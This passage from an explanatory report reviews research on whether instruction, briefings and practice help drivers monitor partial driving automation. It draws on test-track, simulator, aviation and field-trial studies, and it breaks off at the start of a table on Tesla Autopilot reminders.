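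In a similar task, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. A failure changed people's trust and complacency more than correct advice did. A few staged failures might therefore affect drivers more than a long period without failures, at least for a while.

These were control-room tasks in which people could look up the data behind a diagnosis, so the results may not fully apply to driving at 130 km/h. If they do, a driver who has practised with a car that misreads lane markings would watch the markings more closely but might pay no more attention to stationary vehicles. A course would then have to stage many kinds of failure, including some that the manufacturer has not yet discovered.

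### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a more direct test of drivers, which Volvo ran on a test track in Sweden. The 106 drivers were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each followed another vehicle at about 70 km/h in a car whose automation drove almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle from a bend 14 seconds beforehand, but the vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before they would reach it.

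| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instruction to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | Warnings for looking away | The car did not brake; 5 drivers crashed |
| 3 | 60 | 30-minute class, with videos of risky situations | Warnings for looking away; half the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel | The car did not brake; 16 drivers crashed |

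The first experiment shows how quickly people stop monitoring. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car and forbade phones, yet 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The researchers had also told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, which probably made them less attentive.

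Warnings largely solved that problem. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for as long as eight seconds. But across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle, and Victor and colleagues report that they were looking at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it.

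Most of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said afterwards that they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others had trusted the car. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". In signal-detection terms, such drivers had enough evidence but set their criterion for stepping in far too high. Instruction ought to improve this part of monitoring. The class had explained, with a video, that the system did not detect objects on the road and that the driver must brake or steer. Even so, 8 of the 30 trained drivers who met the bag ran into it.

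Looking still mattered in the third experiment, where 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. In the second and third experiments, the drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car, averaging about 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the event, when trust was a natural explanation for having done nothing. Drivers may also act sooner when they think they could die, and these drivers knew they were on a test track with a safety driver on board. Some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous.

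The experiments also support weaker conclusions about training than the published ones. Every group whose car failed to brake had some preparation, so there is no untrained baseline to compare the class against. The crash rate was 31% after the manual and 27% after the class, but the manual group had only 16 drivers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. The half-hour class might have helped a lot or not at all. The experiments do show that it was not enough, since about one trained driver in four crashed, and that getting people to look at the road is not enough either.

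*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, found that when a hazard developed, drivers began to brake or steer significantly later with the automation on than when driving themselves, and came closer to a collision. In manual driving, most of them had acted ahead of the hazard. The study found little sign that they were slower to look at the hazard with the automation on. The one significant difference in when they first looked involved a pedestrian who never stepped into the road, and the researchers suspect it was a chance result.

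### Why the road is a poor teacher

People learn most skills by trying, seeing the result and adjusting. Monitoring a reliable car offers few chances to do this. If a system makes a serious error once every 1,000 hours on average, someone who uses it for 300 hours a year has a 74% chance of seeing no serious errors that year (e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74). A driver who sees none can't find out how good they are at catching them. Halving the number of errors would make the car safer, but it would also give drivers even less practice.

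Drivers mostly learn the wrong lessons from experience on the road. A driver who looks away for ten seconds and looks back to find nothing wrong learns that looking away is fine. In *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?* (Lowy, 2016), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, says that people take one ride, do not crash in ten minutes, and conclude that the system must be ready. If the car makes one serious error in 1,000 hours, more than 99.9% of ten-minute rides will pass without one.

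Mistakes in monitoring often go unnoticed too. Halfway through the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. It steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues had wondered whether this failure would prepare drivers for the obstacle 15 minutes later, but almost a third of the drivers still crashed. The researchers suggest that experience of one kind of problem may not help with another, or that trust recovers within minutes. A simpler possible explanation is that the drivers who did nothing during the drift had seen the car correct its own mistake.

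A driver who brakes early for a stopped lorry never finds out whether the car would have braked, so a necessary intervention and a needless one feel much the same. Over time, the driver may come to see early interventions as overcautious and wait longer. An instructor or a recording could supply the missing feedback, and a simulator can present a year's worth of failures in an afternoon. But frequent failures keep a trainee alert, whereas the most realistic practice for a long, uneventful drive would involve many hours in which nothing goes wrong.

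### What airlines taught their pilots

Airline pilots are the best-known group of people who monitor automation for a living, but airlines did not teach them how to do it until new equipment had begun to cause new kinds of accident. In 1988, a crew chatting before take-off forgot to set the wing flaps. A warning system should have alerted them, but it was not working, and 14 people died.

The aviation industry first tried longer manuals. Boeing's operations manual for the 727-200 had 342 pages in 1970, and a typical one for the 757 had 1,500 in 1983. When manuals proved insufficient, airlines started to teach pilots how the automation worked, how it affected their attention, and how it had changed the job. Some pilots received "turn-it-off training" to counter the habit of trusting the computer over their own judgement. Airlines also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and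 taught techniques for the role.

People who want similar training for drivers credit the airlines' courses with much of the industry's present safety record. US airline crash rates barely changed between 1983 and 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. The rates fell around the time that airlines adopted the new courses. This timing suggests that the training helped, but it doesn't show which part did. Much of the training taught crews to work as a team and check one another, which is of little use to someone driving alone.

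Even this training has limits. Rob Molloy, then the chief highway crash investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, told Lowy that automation still surprised the operators of planes and trains after decades of use. He cited Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors malfunctioned. The confused pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots at cruising altitude usually have more time than drivers to sort out a problem. Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, thought accidents were inevitable if a person had to see something and act within "anything less than several seconds".

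### The people who test automated cars

Safety drivers sit in experimental automated cars on public roads and take over when necessary. Their job resembles a Level 2 driver's much more closely than a pilot's job does, even when the system being tested is Level 3 or 4, because the company expects them to step in before anything goes wrong. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies.

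The companies chose people with long driving experience and fast reactions, and many had worked as taxi, lorry or ride-hailing drivers. They averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers. Training lasted a few weeks to a few months. It began on a test ground and moved to busy city streets, with a coach or senior colleague in the car. One driver described three strict exams that about half the group failed.

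Of the 26 drivers, 24 said they had to pay more attention when supervising than when driving. Few said that their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said that it improved. This seems to contradict 80 years of vigilance research, but Chu and colleagues suggest several explanations. The drivers supervised a faulty system on unpredictable city roads, typically for no more than an hour at a time. They also worried about their own safety and their jobs. The study relied on interviews and did not measure attention, and drivers who admitted to inattention would have been admitting to negligence.

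The interviews are more informative about how people learn to supervise. Many of the drivers found classroom theory hard to use in an emergency. One had learned from the company that the radar often missed low objects, but could not act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared, and remembered it only afterwards. Another needed about a year to get to know the car. The drivers learned largely by trial and error, which works when a car makes frequent errors. Each software update could change the car's behaviour, and after the first months companies seldom checked whether a driver's understanding of the car was still correct.

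Companies also told their drivers how readily to take over. Some asked them to wait so that engineers could see what the car would do, and others wanted them to step in at the first sign of trouble. In calm conditions most drivers adjusted as asked, which suggests that instruction can change a person's criterion for taking over. In an emergency they followed their instincts, and 21 of the 26 said they preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be right. The reverse happened on Volvo's test track. Months of seeing a car make mistakes may make drivers readier to take over, even though half an hour of hearing about such mistakes did not.

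Even a paid, trained supervisor can fail badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had previously put two people in each test car, but this driver was alone. Stanton cites the crash as a sign that problems researchers had predicted two decades earlier were now occurring.

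### Supports that private drivers lack

Pilots and safety drivers are trained, but their employers also select them and can dismiss those who prove unsuitable. Buyers of Level 2 cars go through no such selection and need only an ordinary licence. Selection may explain part of the apparent effect of training, since a course that half the candidates fail also removes those who were worst at the job.

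Working hours are another difference. A break within the hour limits the decline in attention but does not prevent it, because the decline begins in the first 30 minutes. A private driver can monitor for four hours on the way to a holiday, and may turn the automation on because they are tired, which is when monitoring is hardest.

An airline cockpit has a pilot whose stated job is to monitor, and some safety drivers travel with an engineer, but a passenger in a private car has no such duty and will often be asleep or on the phone. A second person is no guarantee, since automation bias also affects teams, but a colleague would probably have noticed a safety driver looking at a phone. In-car cameras can also detect this, and the Volvo warnings suggest that they can do it well. They can't easily detect when a driver who is looking straight at a rubbish bag expects the car to steer around it.

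Airlines also retest their pilots at regular intervals, whereas a private driver may go decades without anyone checking how they drive, let alone how they supervise an automated system. Repeat testing would be among the easiest of these supports to copy, at least in principle. But like the driving exam, it could not easily show whether people keep monitoring, and the safety drivers' experience suggests that drivers would have to retake the test whenever an update changed the car.

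## What instruction and take-over practice change

A course may teach drivers more about a system without making them monitor it better. Researchers have mostly measured knowledge, which takes only a questionnaire. Some recent experiments also recorded where drivers looked, when they switched the system off and how quickly they took over control.

### What people know after a course

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments at Pennsylvania State University, each with 60 drivers. The training courses covered adaptive cruise control, a lane-keeping system that nudges a drifting car back into its lane, and a Level 2 system that steers continuously, modelled on Hyundai's.

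In the first experiment, 20 drivers watched a video about what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they work badly, such as in fog or on roads with faded lane markings. Another 20 watched a version that also covered drivers' weaknesses, including trusting the car too much and assuming it is safe to use a phone. The last 20 watched the first video after an experimenter had gone through their mistakes on a knowledge test.

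Scores on adaptive cruise control rose from 70% to 82% in the group that watched the plain video, from 75% to 86% in the group that watched the video about drivers' weaknesses, and from 62% to 91% in the group that got feedback. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches best. They may be right, but the tests before and after the video had the same questions, and the computer showed the feedback group the right answers in between, so part of that group's 29-point gain is probably memory for those answers. On the Level 2 system, the three groups gained similar amounts (15, 12 and 16 points).

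The second experiment taught the same content to four groups of 15 drivers in different ways. One group watched a video, and another clicked through a version with questions and practice clips. The other two went out in a Hyundai Elantra on a one-mile test track with a sharp curve and a mock roadworks zone where barrels hid the lane lines. The experimenter drove and demonstrated the systems for one of these groups, while participants in the other did the driving. All four groups knew more afterwards, and the two track groups gained somewhat more than the others after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge.

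Cheaper methods also work, at least as measured by a quiz. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) split 36 middle-aged and older people in Michigan into three groups of 12. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, another read an illustrated summary on a tablet, and the third worked through eight simulator scenarios in which a system reached its limits, such as a lane closure marked only by cones. None of the participants had used the systems before.

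The researchers estimated that true-or-false scores rose by 28 percentage points after the manual but only 11 after the simulator. They estimated that multiple-choice scores rose by 49 points after the manual, 67 after the summary and 40 after the simulator. Within a week, the participants returned, drove on a real motorway for over half an hour and retook the quiz. By then, the differences between the methods were no longer significant.

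So people can learn the facts from almost any material if someone has them study it. The manual worked well here because researchers asked people to read it, which most owners aren't asked to do.

The motorway drive could have shown whether knowledge affected behaviour, but the researchers measured only how often people switched the systems on and for how long. The summary group activated lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. It is hard to see why the paper describes this as safer use, since frequent activation might reflect confidence, a driver who sensibly kept switching the system off, or a system that kept disengaging.

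### From knowing to switching off

After their courses, the Pennsylvania drivers drove in a simulator. The researchers told them which system to use and asked them to turn it off when they thought it had reached its limits. The drivers then encountered several of these limits, including a dark tunnel, fog, faded lines and heavy traffic.

In the first experiment, all three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time, and they did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. The situation mattered much more than the course. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers switched off adaptive cruise control, but only 43% did so in the dark tunnel, and 48% switched off lane keeping where the lines had faded. Some drivers made the opposite error, with 42% failing to leave the Level 2 system on for a moderate motorway bend that it could handle.

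The second experiment gave a similar result. The knowledge scores below are averages over the three systems, and each driver made nine decisions.

| Training | Knowledge afterwards | Correct decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | 85% | 96 of 135 (71%) |
| Video with questions | 89% | 94 of 135 (70%) |
| Demonstration in a car | 93% | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Practice in a car | 89% | 92 of 135 (68%) |

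The best-informed group made the fewest correct decisions, but the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, so this is no reason to think knowledge does harm. The groups were also small enough that a real benefit of ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

In both experiments, no course led to significantly better decisions than another, even when it taught more. The results can't show whether training improves decisions compared with no training, because every driver had some. The Volvo test-track drivers had no untrained comparison group either.

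The scoring of correct decisions is also questionable. The automation never failed in the first experiment, and the car kept its distance as usual even in the dark tunnel. A few drivers explained afterwards that they had left the system on because nothing seemed wrong. The researchers scored this as an error, but a driver who watches the car closely, sees that it is working properly and stays ready to brake is arguably monitoring it well. The score measures whether drivers respect a list of operating limits, which is related to whether they would catch a mistake but is not the same.

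The second experiment did include a real failure, in which the cruise control did not keep its distance and the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Most drivers braked, but eight of the 60 crashed. Another 12 crashed on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control on. According to Zhang and colleagues, these drivers had apparently not anticipated the curve or not realised that the system would keep its speed. The course had covered this, and half of the drivers had driven round a sharp curve on the test track earlier that day.

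One course did affect the driving itself. In the first experiment, drivers who had learned about their own weaknesses kept a steadier position in the lane at the limits than those who had received feedback, by about nine centimetres on the usual measure of weaving. The researchers suggest that the course made people more cautious. If so, it did not make them more cautious in deciding when to take over.

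Other studies suggest that knowledge helps most when it closely matches the event. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, describes a simulator study in which drivers who knew of a particular limitation, such as adaptive cruise control not reacting to stationary vehicles, took over sooner when they met it. In another study, explaining how the sensors worked and how far they could detect things did not help people decide when they would need to take over, probably because it is hard to reason from a radar's range to a decision while the traffic is changing.

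### Forty-one limitations or two crashes

Much existing training follows the owner's manual and is limitation-focused, meaning it lists situations where the system may fail. DeGuzman thinks this is the wrong thing to teach because the lists are long, drivers forget them, and few would volunteer to sit through them. The thesis tests an alternative, responsibility-focused training, which stresses what the driver must do whenever the system is on.

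DeGuzman made a limitation-focused video and a responsibility-focused video, each about eight minutes long and beginning with a short explanation of the systems. The limitation-focused video then went through 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping may not, each with a picture. The responsibility-focused video showed only two situations. In one, a driver looking at a phone crashes when a slower vehicle cuts in. The scene then repeats with the driver watching the road and braking in time. The other follows the same pattern, with a car that drifts out of its lane where the markings are missing.

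In an online study, 62 Canadian drivers watched one of the two videos. About half had used both systems before. They also watched 16 dashcam clips, half of which showed situations where a driver would need to step in, and described what they would do in each if the systems were on. They did this before the video, straight after it, and four to nine weeks later.

DeGuzman scored both sensitivity (d′), here the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart, and the criterion for stepping in. Drivers with no experience of the systems became better at telling the clips apart and were still better at the follow-up. Which video they had seen made no significant difference. Experienced drivers did not improve significantly. All participants watched a video and saw the same 16 clips three times, so some of the inexperienced drivers' improvement could have come from seeing the clips again.

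The two videos affected the criterion differently. Straight after the limitation-focused video, people leaned towards saying they would take control whether or not they needed to, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. DeGuzman counts this bias as a drawback, since people who distrust a system everywhere may stop using it and lose whatever safety benefit it has. For drivers who keep it on, though, some bias towards taking control is desirable because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so it is unfortunate that the bias faded.

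The list also put some people off. Among newcomers who had seen it, 44% were less interested in using the systems than before, compared with 13% in each of the other groups, although the association was not statistically significant. One of them objected that "you still have to pay full attention so it's like, what's the point?" Level 2 systems do require full attention, and someone who decides to drive by hand for that reason no longer has to monitor the automation.

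More worryingly, two newcomers who had seen the list said they would now feel more comfortable doing other things at the wheel in conditions where the system should work. One compared such conditions to a green light. People can easily take a list of exceptions to mean that everything else is safe. The responsibility-focused video did not prevent this thinking either. Across both groups, nine people said they would do more distracting things with the systems on than before training, while 31% of participants said they would do less. Before training, 61% had said they were more likely to do other tasks with the systems on than off, and afterwards around half still did.

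These were all stated intentions. DeGuzman then put 40 drivers in a simulator. Of these, 13 had seen the limitation-focused video, 13 the responsibility-focused one, and 14 neither. An attention monitor warned all of them when they looked away for too long, so the experiment tested whether a video adds anything to such warnings. Drivers could do a distracting task on a screen beside the dashboard, and the researchers promised a bonus for doing well at both the task and driving. Each driver faced eight developing conflicts. The car could brake hard enough by itself in four of them, and the driver had to act in the other four.

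Drivers who had seen the responsibility-focused video made fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at the distracting task and took over sooner when a conflict arose. DeGuzman found no such benefit from the limitation-focused video.

This is the most encouraging result for a short course because it shows effects on drivers' glances and responses, not just their knowledge. The groups had 13 or 14 people each, though, and the videos differed in format as well as message. One told two stories in which somebody crashes, and the other showed 41 captioned pictures. A video that told vivid stories about limitations might have worked just as well.

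The way a system is described can make drivers less careful. In a study that DeGuzman describes, Singer and Jenness trained people on a system called either "AutonoDrive", with an optimistic account of its abilities, or "DriveAssist", with a more realistic one. The AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system could do and spent more time with their hands off the wheel. Körber and colleagues found that drivers who had heard that take-overs were unlikely and not very critical took longer to respond when one became necessary. Increasing monitoring seems to take more skill than reducing it, which a few minutes of reassurance can do.

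### A five-minute briefing before an emergency

In 2026, researchers in Japan tested briefings of about five minutes on 55 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Twenty were told only that the car could drive itself, that they must watch the road, and that they must take over if an alert sounded. Fifteen received a capability-focused briefing on how the cameras detect the surroundings and why bad weather impairs them. The other 20 received a limitation-focused briefing on the conditions in which the system works and those in which it may fail.

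The drivers then supervised the car for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h. At the end, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the automation could match, and an alert prompted the drivers to take over. The researchers measured take-over time from the alert to the first substantial movement of the wheel or a pedal.

| Briefing | Median take-over time |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 2.7 seconds |
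| Capability-focused | 2.1 seconds |
| Limitation-focused | 2.8 seconds |

Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that the limitation-focused group would be fastest. They suggest that a rule about rain or fog gives a driver nothing to do on a clear day, and that some people may have waited for bad weather instead of watching all the time. That would be the same mistake as with the green light in DeGuzman's interviews. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The limitation-focused group reported the most mind-wandering, at 39 on a 100-point scale compared with 28 and 29 in the other groups, but the difference was not significant, and the groups did not differ in how systematically they scanned the road and mirrors.

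The capability-focused group looked more at the car's displays, at least during the 24 seconds around an earlier cut-in by another car. This may be why they responded quickly to an alert. If so, they would lose that advantage when no alert appears. This would also fit the study in which explaining the sensors did not help people decide when to step in, since responding to an alert doesn't require that decision.

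Each driver faced only one emergency, so the evidence is limited. One driver in the minimal group took 22.9 seconds to respond. The published results also list 21 take-over times for the limitation-focused group, which had 20 members, so at least one of those counts is wrong.

In both the Toronto and Japanese simulator studies, telling drivers about the system's limitations did not make them take over faster, and another kind of instruction worked better. The studies seem to differ on whether training is better than little or none. DeGuzman attributes earlier take-overs to the responsibility-focused video, whereas neither of the fuller Japanese briefings was significantly better than the minimal one.

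Another study, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, favours training. As DeGuzman reports, they compared drivers who had received training based on an owner's manual, drivers who had received none, and people who had used adaptive cruise control in their own cars for six months. All of them drove in a simulator and had to take control of the speed several times. The trained group responded fastest and the untrained group slowest. Owner's manuals consist largely of limitations, so this result is a reason not to dismiss such lists altogether. They may be useful when they include the thing that goes wrong and are short enough to remember. But adaptive cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, which keeps people more involved than a Level 2 system does.

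### Practising the take-over itself

Another approach is to train people to resume control, which takes a few seconds, rather than to monitor the system. Take-overs are easier to teach because they have a clear beginning, end quickly, and can be practiced twenty times in an afternoon. This training is best suited to Level 3.

Emily Shaw, David Large and Gary Burnett at the University of Nottingham developed a take-over routine called CHAT ("CHeck, Assess and Takeover"), which works like the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" sequence that British learners memorise. When the car requests a take-over, the driver first checks the road ahead and the mirrors, then assesses what those checks have revealed, such as a hazard ahead or a vehicle alongside, and only then takes the controls. In a simulator trial, drivers who had learned the routine made more of these visual checks before resuming control than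 drivers who had received only the kind of information found in an operating manual.

The order of the steps guards against the natural reaction of grabbing the wheel as soon as the alarm sounds and looking around afterwards. It also means that a well-trained driver may take over more slowly than an untrained one, and so score worse in experiments that treat the fastest response as the best. But when a Level 3 car keeps driving for several seconds after its take-over request, it is worth taking a second or two to look first.

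The routine is much less useful at Level 2. The Volvo drivers had only about three seconds to act, and no request prompted them to start the routine. A Level 2 driver should also have already done the checking and assessing as part of monitoring.

To study how much practice people need, Payre and colleagues gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice with a simulated fully automated car, and later put them in an emergency where they had to take back manual control. After simple practice, drivers who trusted the car more took longer to react, but after elaborate practice, trust and reaction time were unrelated. Payre and colleagues infer that fuller practice can protect people from the effects of trusting too much. That is plausible, but a correlation found in only one of two groups is weak evidence, and it does not mean that elaborate practice made drivers faster overall.

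Virtual reality could make this kind of practice cheap enough for car dealers to offer. Sportillo and colleagues prepared 60 people for a conditionally automated car with a user manual, a basic driving simulator or a virtual-reality headset, then tested them in a more advanced simulator. Both groups that practised responded to take-over requests faster than the group that read the manual. This is roughly what one would expect, since they had already rehearsed the task in the test. The result does suggest that a headset is good enough for learning which pedal or button returns control before driving at motorway speed.

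Practice in a real car has given less consistent results. In the second Pennsylvania experiment, drivers who had practised on the test track took 9.8 seconds on average to switch off adaptive cruise control at its limits. Those who had watched the experimenter demonstrate it from the passenger seat took 5.6 seconds. Timing generally started when the driver could first see the curve or the tunnel, so these are not emergency reaction times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that driving an unfamiliar car with unfamiliar systems may have left people with too little attention for the lesson. Each average comes from only about 30 decisions, and the individual times varied widely.

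A demonstration can also make people too comfortable. Singer and Jenness compared a manual, a video and an on-road demonstration. Participants given the demonstration rated their training as more useful than the others did, but the demonstration did not clearly improve their knowledge of the system's limitations. When they drove the car themselves, they spent more time with their hands away from the wheel and their foot away from the pedals. An instructor with half an hour on a public road will mostly show the system working well, and seeing that firsthand is persuasive.

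### What the tests leave out

Drivers in all these experiments had good reason to expect trouble. The Pennsylvania drivers had been told to switch the system off when it reached its limits, and they met a new scenario about every two or three minutes. In DeGuzman's simulator, the conflicts came about three minutes apart. The Japanese drivers waited longest, at 15 minutes, but even that is short for a test of vigilance. A course might well help someone who is alert and expecting a problem but do nothing for the same person after an hour on a quiet motorway, and none of these experiments could have detected this.

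Small errors are common on real roads. In road tests cited by Zhang and colleagues at Penn State, the American motoring association AAA drove cars with five Level 2 systems and recorded a problem about once every eight miles. Most involved the steering, such as wandering within the lane or leaving it. An instructor could teach drivers to treat each wobble as a reminder that the car makes mistakes. But drivers can feel a wobble, so it is easier to notice than the car's failure to detect a stationary lorry.

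Simulators also change what drivers have to do. The Pennsylvania drivers had to press a button to show that they had recognised a limit of the lane-keeping system. In a real car they could have just steered, and some may have known that the lines had faded without seeing a need to press the button. The lack of real danger may also have made people slower to intervene, as on the Volvo track. The Michigan drivers were on a real motorway, but an experimenter sat beside them to answer questions, and the researchers did not measure take-overs.

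These experiments provide little evidence about how long the effects of training last. The Pennsylvania, Toronto and Japanese simulator studies tested drivers on the day of their training. DeGuzman's online study followed up after five weeks on average, but recorded only what people said they would do. In the meantime, 25 of its participants had used the systems on the road, and only three of them had encountered a limitation. Drivers who learn a list of 41 limitations will therefore get very little practice at recognising them before they forget them. A rule to keep watching the road may be easier to remember because it applies on every trip, but none of these studies tested whether drivers still followed it months later.

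It is also unclear how far training carries over to events that it did not cover. Zhang and colleagues at Penn State suggest that training in the car helped most in situations like those on the test track, while video prepared people for a wider range. Their counts support this only in part:

| Situation in the simulator | Correct after training in the car | Correct after video training |
|---|---|---|
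| Sharp curve, Level 2 system (similar to the track) | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Sharp curve, adaptive cruise control (similar to the track) | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Roadworks, Level 2 system (similar to the track) | 18 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Dark tunnel, adaptive cruise control (not on the track) | 17 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

In the first row, the drivers who had been on the track did clearly better, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 comparisons, and there were nine scenarios in which it could have occurred. On the other curve and in the roadworks, having been through something similar the same day made almost no difference. This agrees with the control-room experiments, in which people who had practised with one kind of failure were no better at catching another. It also raises the possibility that practice does not carry over reliably even to the same kind of failure.

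A more convincing test would give a course to only some new owners of Level 2 cars, then observe both groups in their own cars for several months without announcing any hazards. Serious errors would be too rare to compare, so the trial would measure how often drivers look away from the road. Many of these cars already have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, so a manufacturer could run the trial with little extra equipment if its customers agreed.

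## What drivers learn from using the system

Drivers who use an automated system for a few weeks get better at handling it, which should make them safer. But they also find that it almost never fails, and that gives them a reason to stop watching.

### Getting used to the car

Drivers learn the basics quickly. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their learning followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement, so most of the gain comes early. Learning, trust and acceptance all levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours of driving. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports that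 other researchers think two to three weeks of daily use is more realistic, and adds that a system that also steers may take longer to learn.

It is less clear how much this familiarity helps when something goes wrong. In *Learning from experience*, Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014) used a simulator to test 31 drivers, 21 of whom had driven with adaptive cruise control before. Each driver drove by hand, with adaptive cruise control, and with cruise control plus automatic steering. In each condition, a car in the next lane indicated and suddenly cut in ahead. When the cruise control was on, it took about a second to detect the new car and accelerated in the meantime.

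With the automation on, experienced users braked sooner than newcomers. The two groups were equally fast when driving by hand, which suggests that the advantage came from knowing the system and not from being quicker drivers in general. Both groups still braked later with automation than without it, by about two seconds according to *Automation and the nature of driving* (Larsson, 2013), the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment.

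Larsson suggests that drivers may have learned to respond to the car's acceleration instead of to the traffic. This would help them when the car accelerates at the wrong moment, but not when it holds its speed towards a stationary lorry, because they would feel nothing unusual.

In other situations in the same simulator, experience made no difference or seemed to make things worse. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a broken-down car, experienced users and newcomers behaved alike. When the cruise control lost track of the vehicle ahead in a sharp curve and sped up, only experienced users crossed the lane markings. They also trusted the cruise control more than newcomers did. However, the experienced users had chosen to use cruise control long before the study, so they may have differed from the newcomers in other ways.

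Larsson, however, analysed several hundred cut-ins recorded from Volvos in ordinary traffic and found that drivers braked somewhat sooner with adaptive cruise control on than without it. These drivers chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so mostly in easy traffic. The analysis also counted only cut-ins in which the driver braked, so it would have left out anyone who failed to respond.

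The benefit of practice is clearest for take-over requests at Level 3. *Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020) cites simulator experiments by Gold and colleagues covering more than 700 take-overs. How well drivers took over depended strongly on repetition, the time available and traffic density, and much less on age and what they had been doing beforehand. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 143 papers in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* and concluded that drivers with more experience of automated driving take over faster.

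Most of these experiments took place in simulators. As in the training experiments, people may do well partly because they expect trouble, so the gain may not last through six months of uneventful driving. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* raises this problem of expectation for experiments that stage the same emergency several times.

### A month with the car

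Researchers have lent people cars fitted with cameras to find out how they behave once they are used to automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has run several of these trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the first, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) observed ten people using a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). At first they were about as attentive with the system on as when driving by hand. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using it, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

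*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups and reanalysed the first, for a total of 29 drivers. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on other tasks that used their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 |
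|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. By the second fortnight, they were more distracted with it. We would expect this if drivers relax as they come to trust the system, but the evidence is limited. In those last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and group B used it for about 36 minutes. The rise in group A was not statistically significant. In group B, it came entirely from activities like eating and grooming, while use of phones and screens fell, so one or two drivers who often ate or groomed at the wheel could account for much of it.

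Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable, and they show no significant change. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They may have grown comfortable within days, which a comparison of fortnights would miss. The researchers had also trained them differently, emphasising the system's benefits and demonstrating it before letting them try it, whereas they taught groups A and B mainly about its operating conditions and limitations. The trial can't show whether this made group C less careful, because the software had also changed and group C drove more than the others.

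A trial with Teslas gives a clearer example of learning. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Model 3 for a month, including 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. When the car detected no turning force on the steering wheel for a while, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver did not respond, the car began to beep, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

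| Reminders per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
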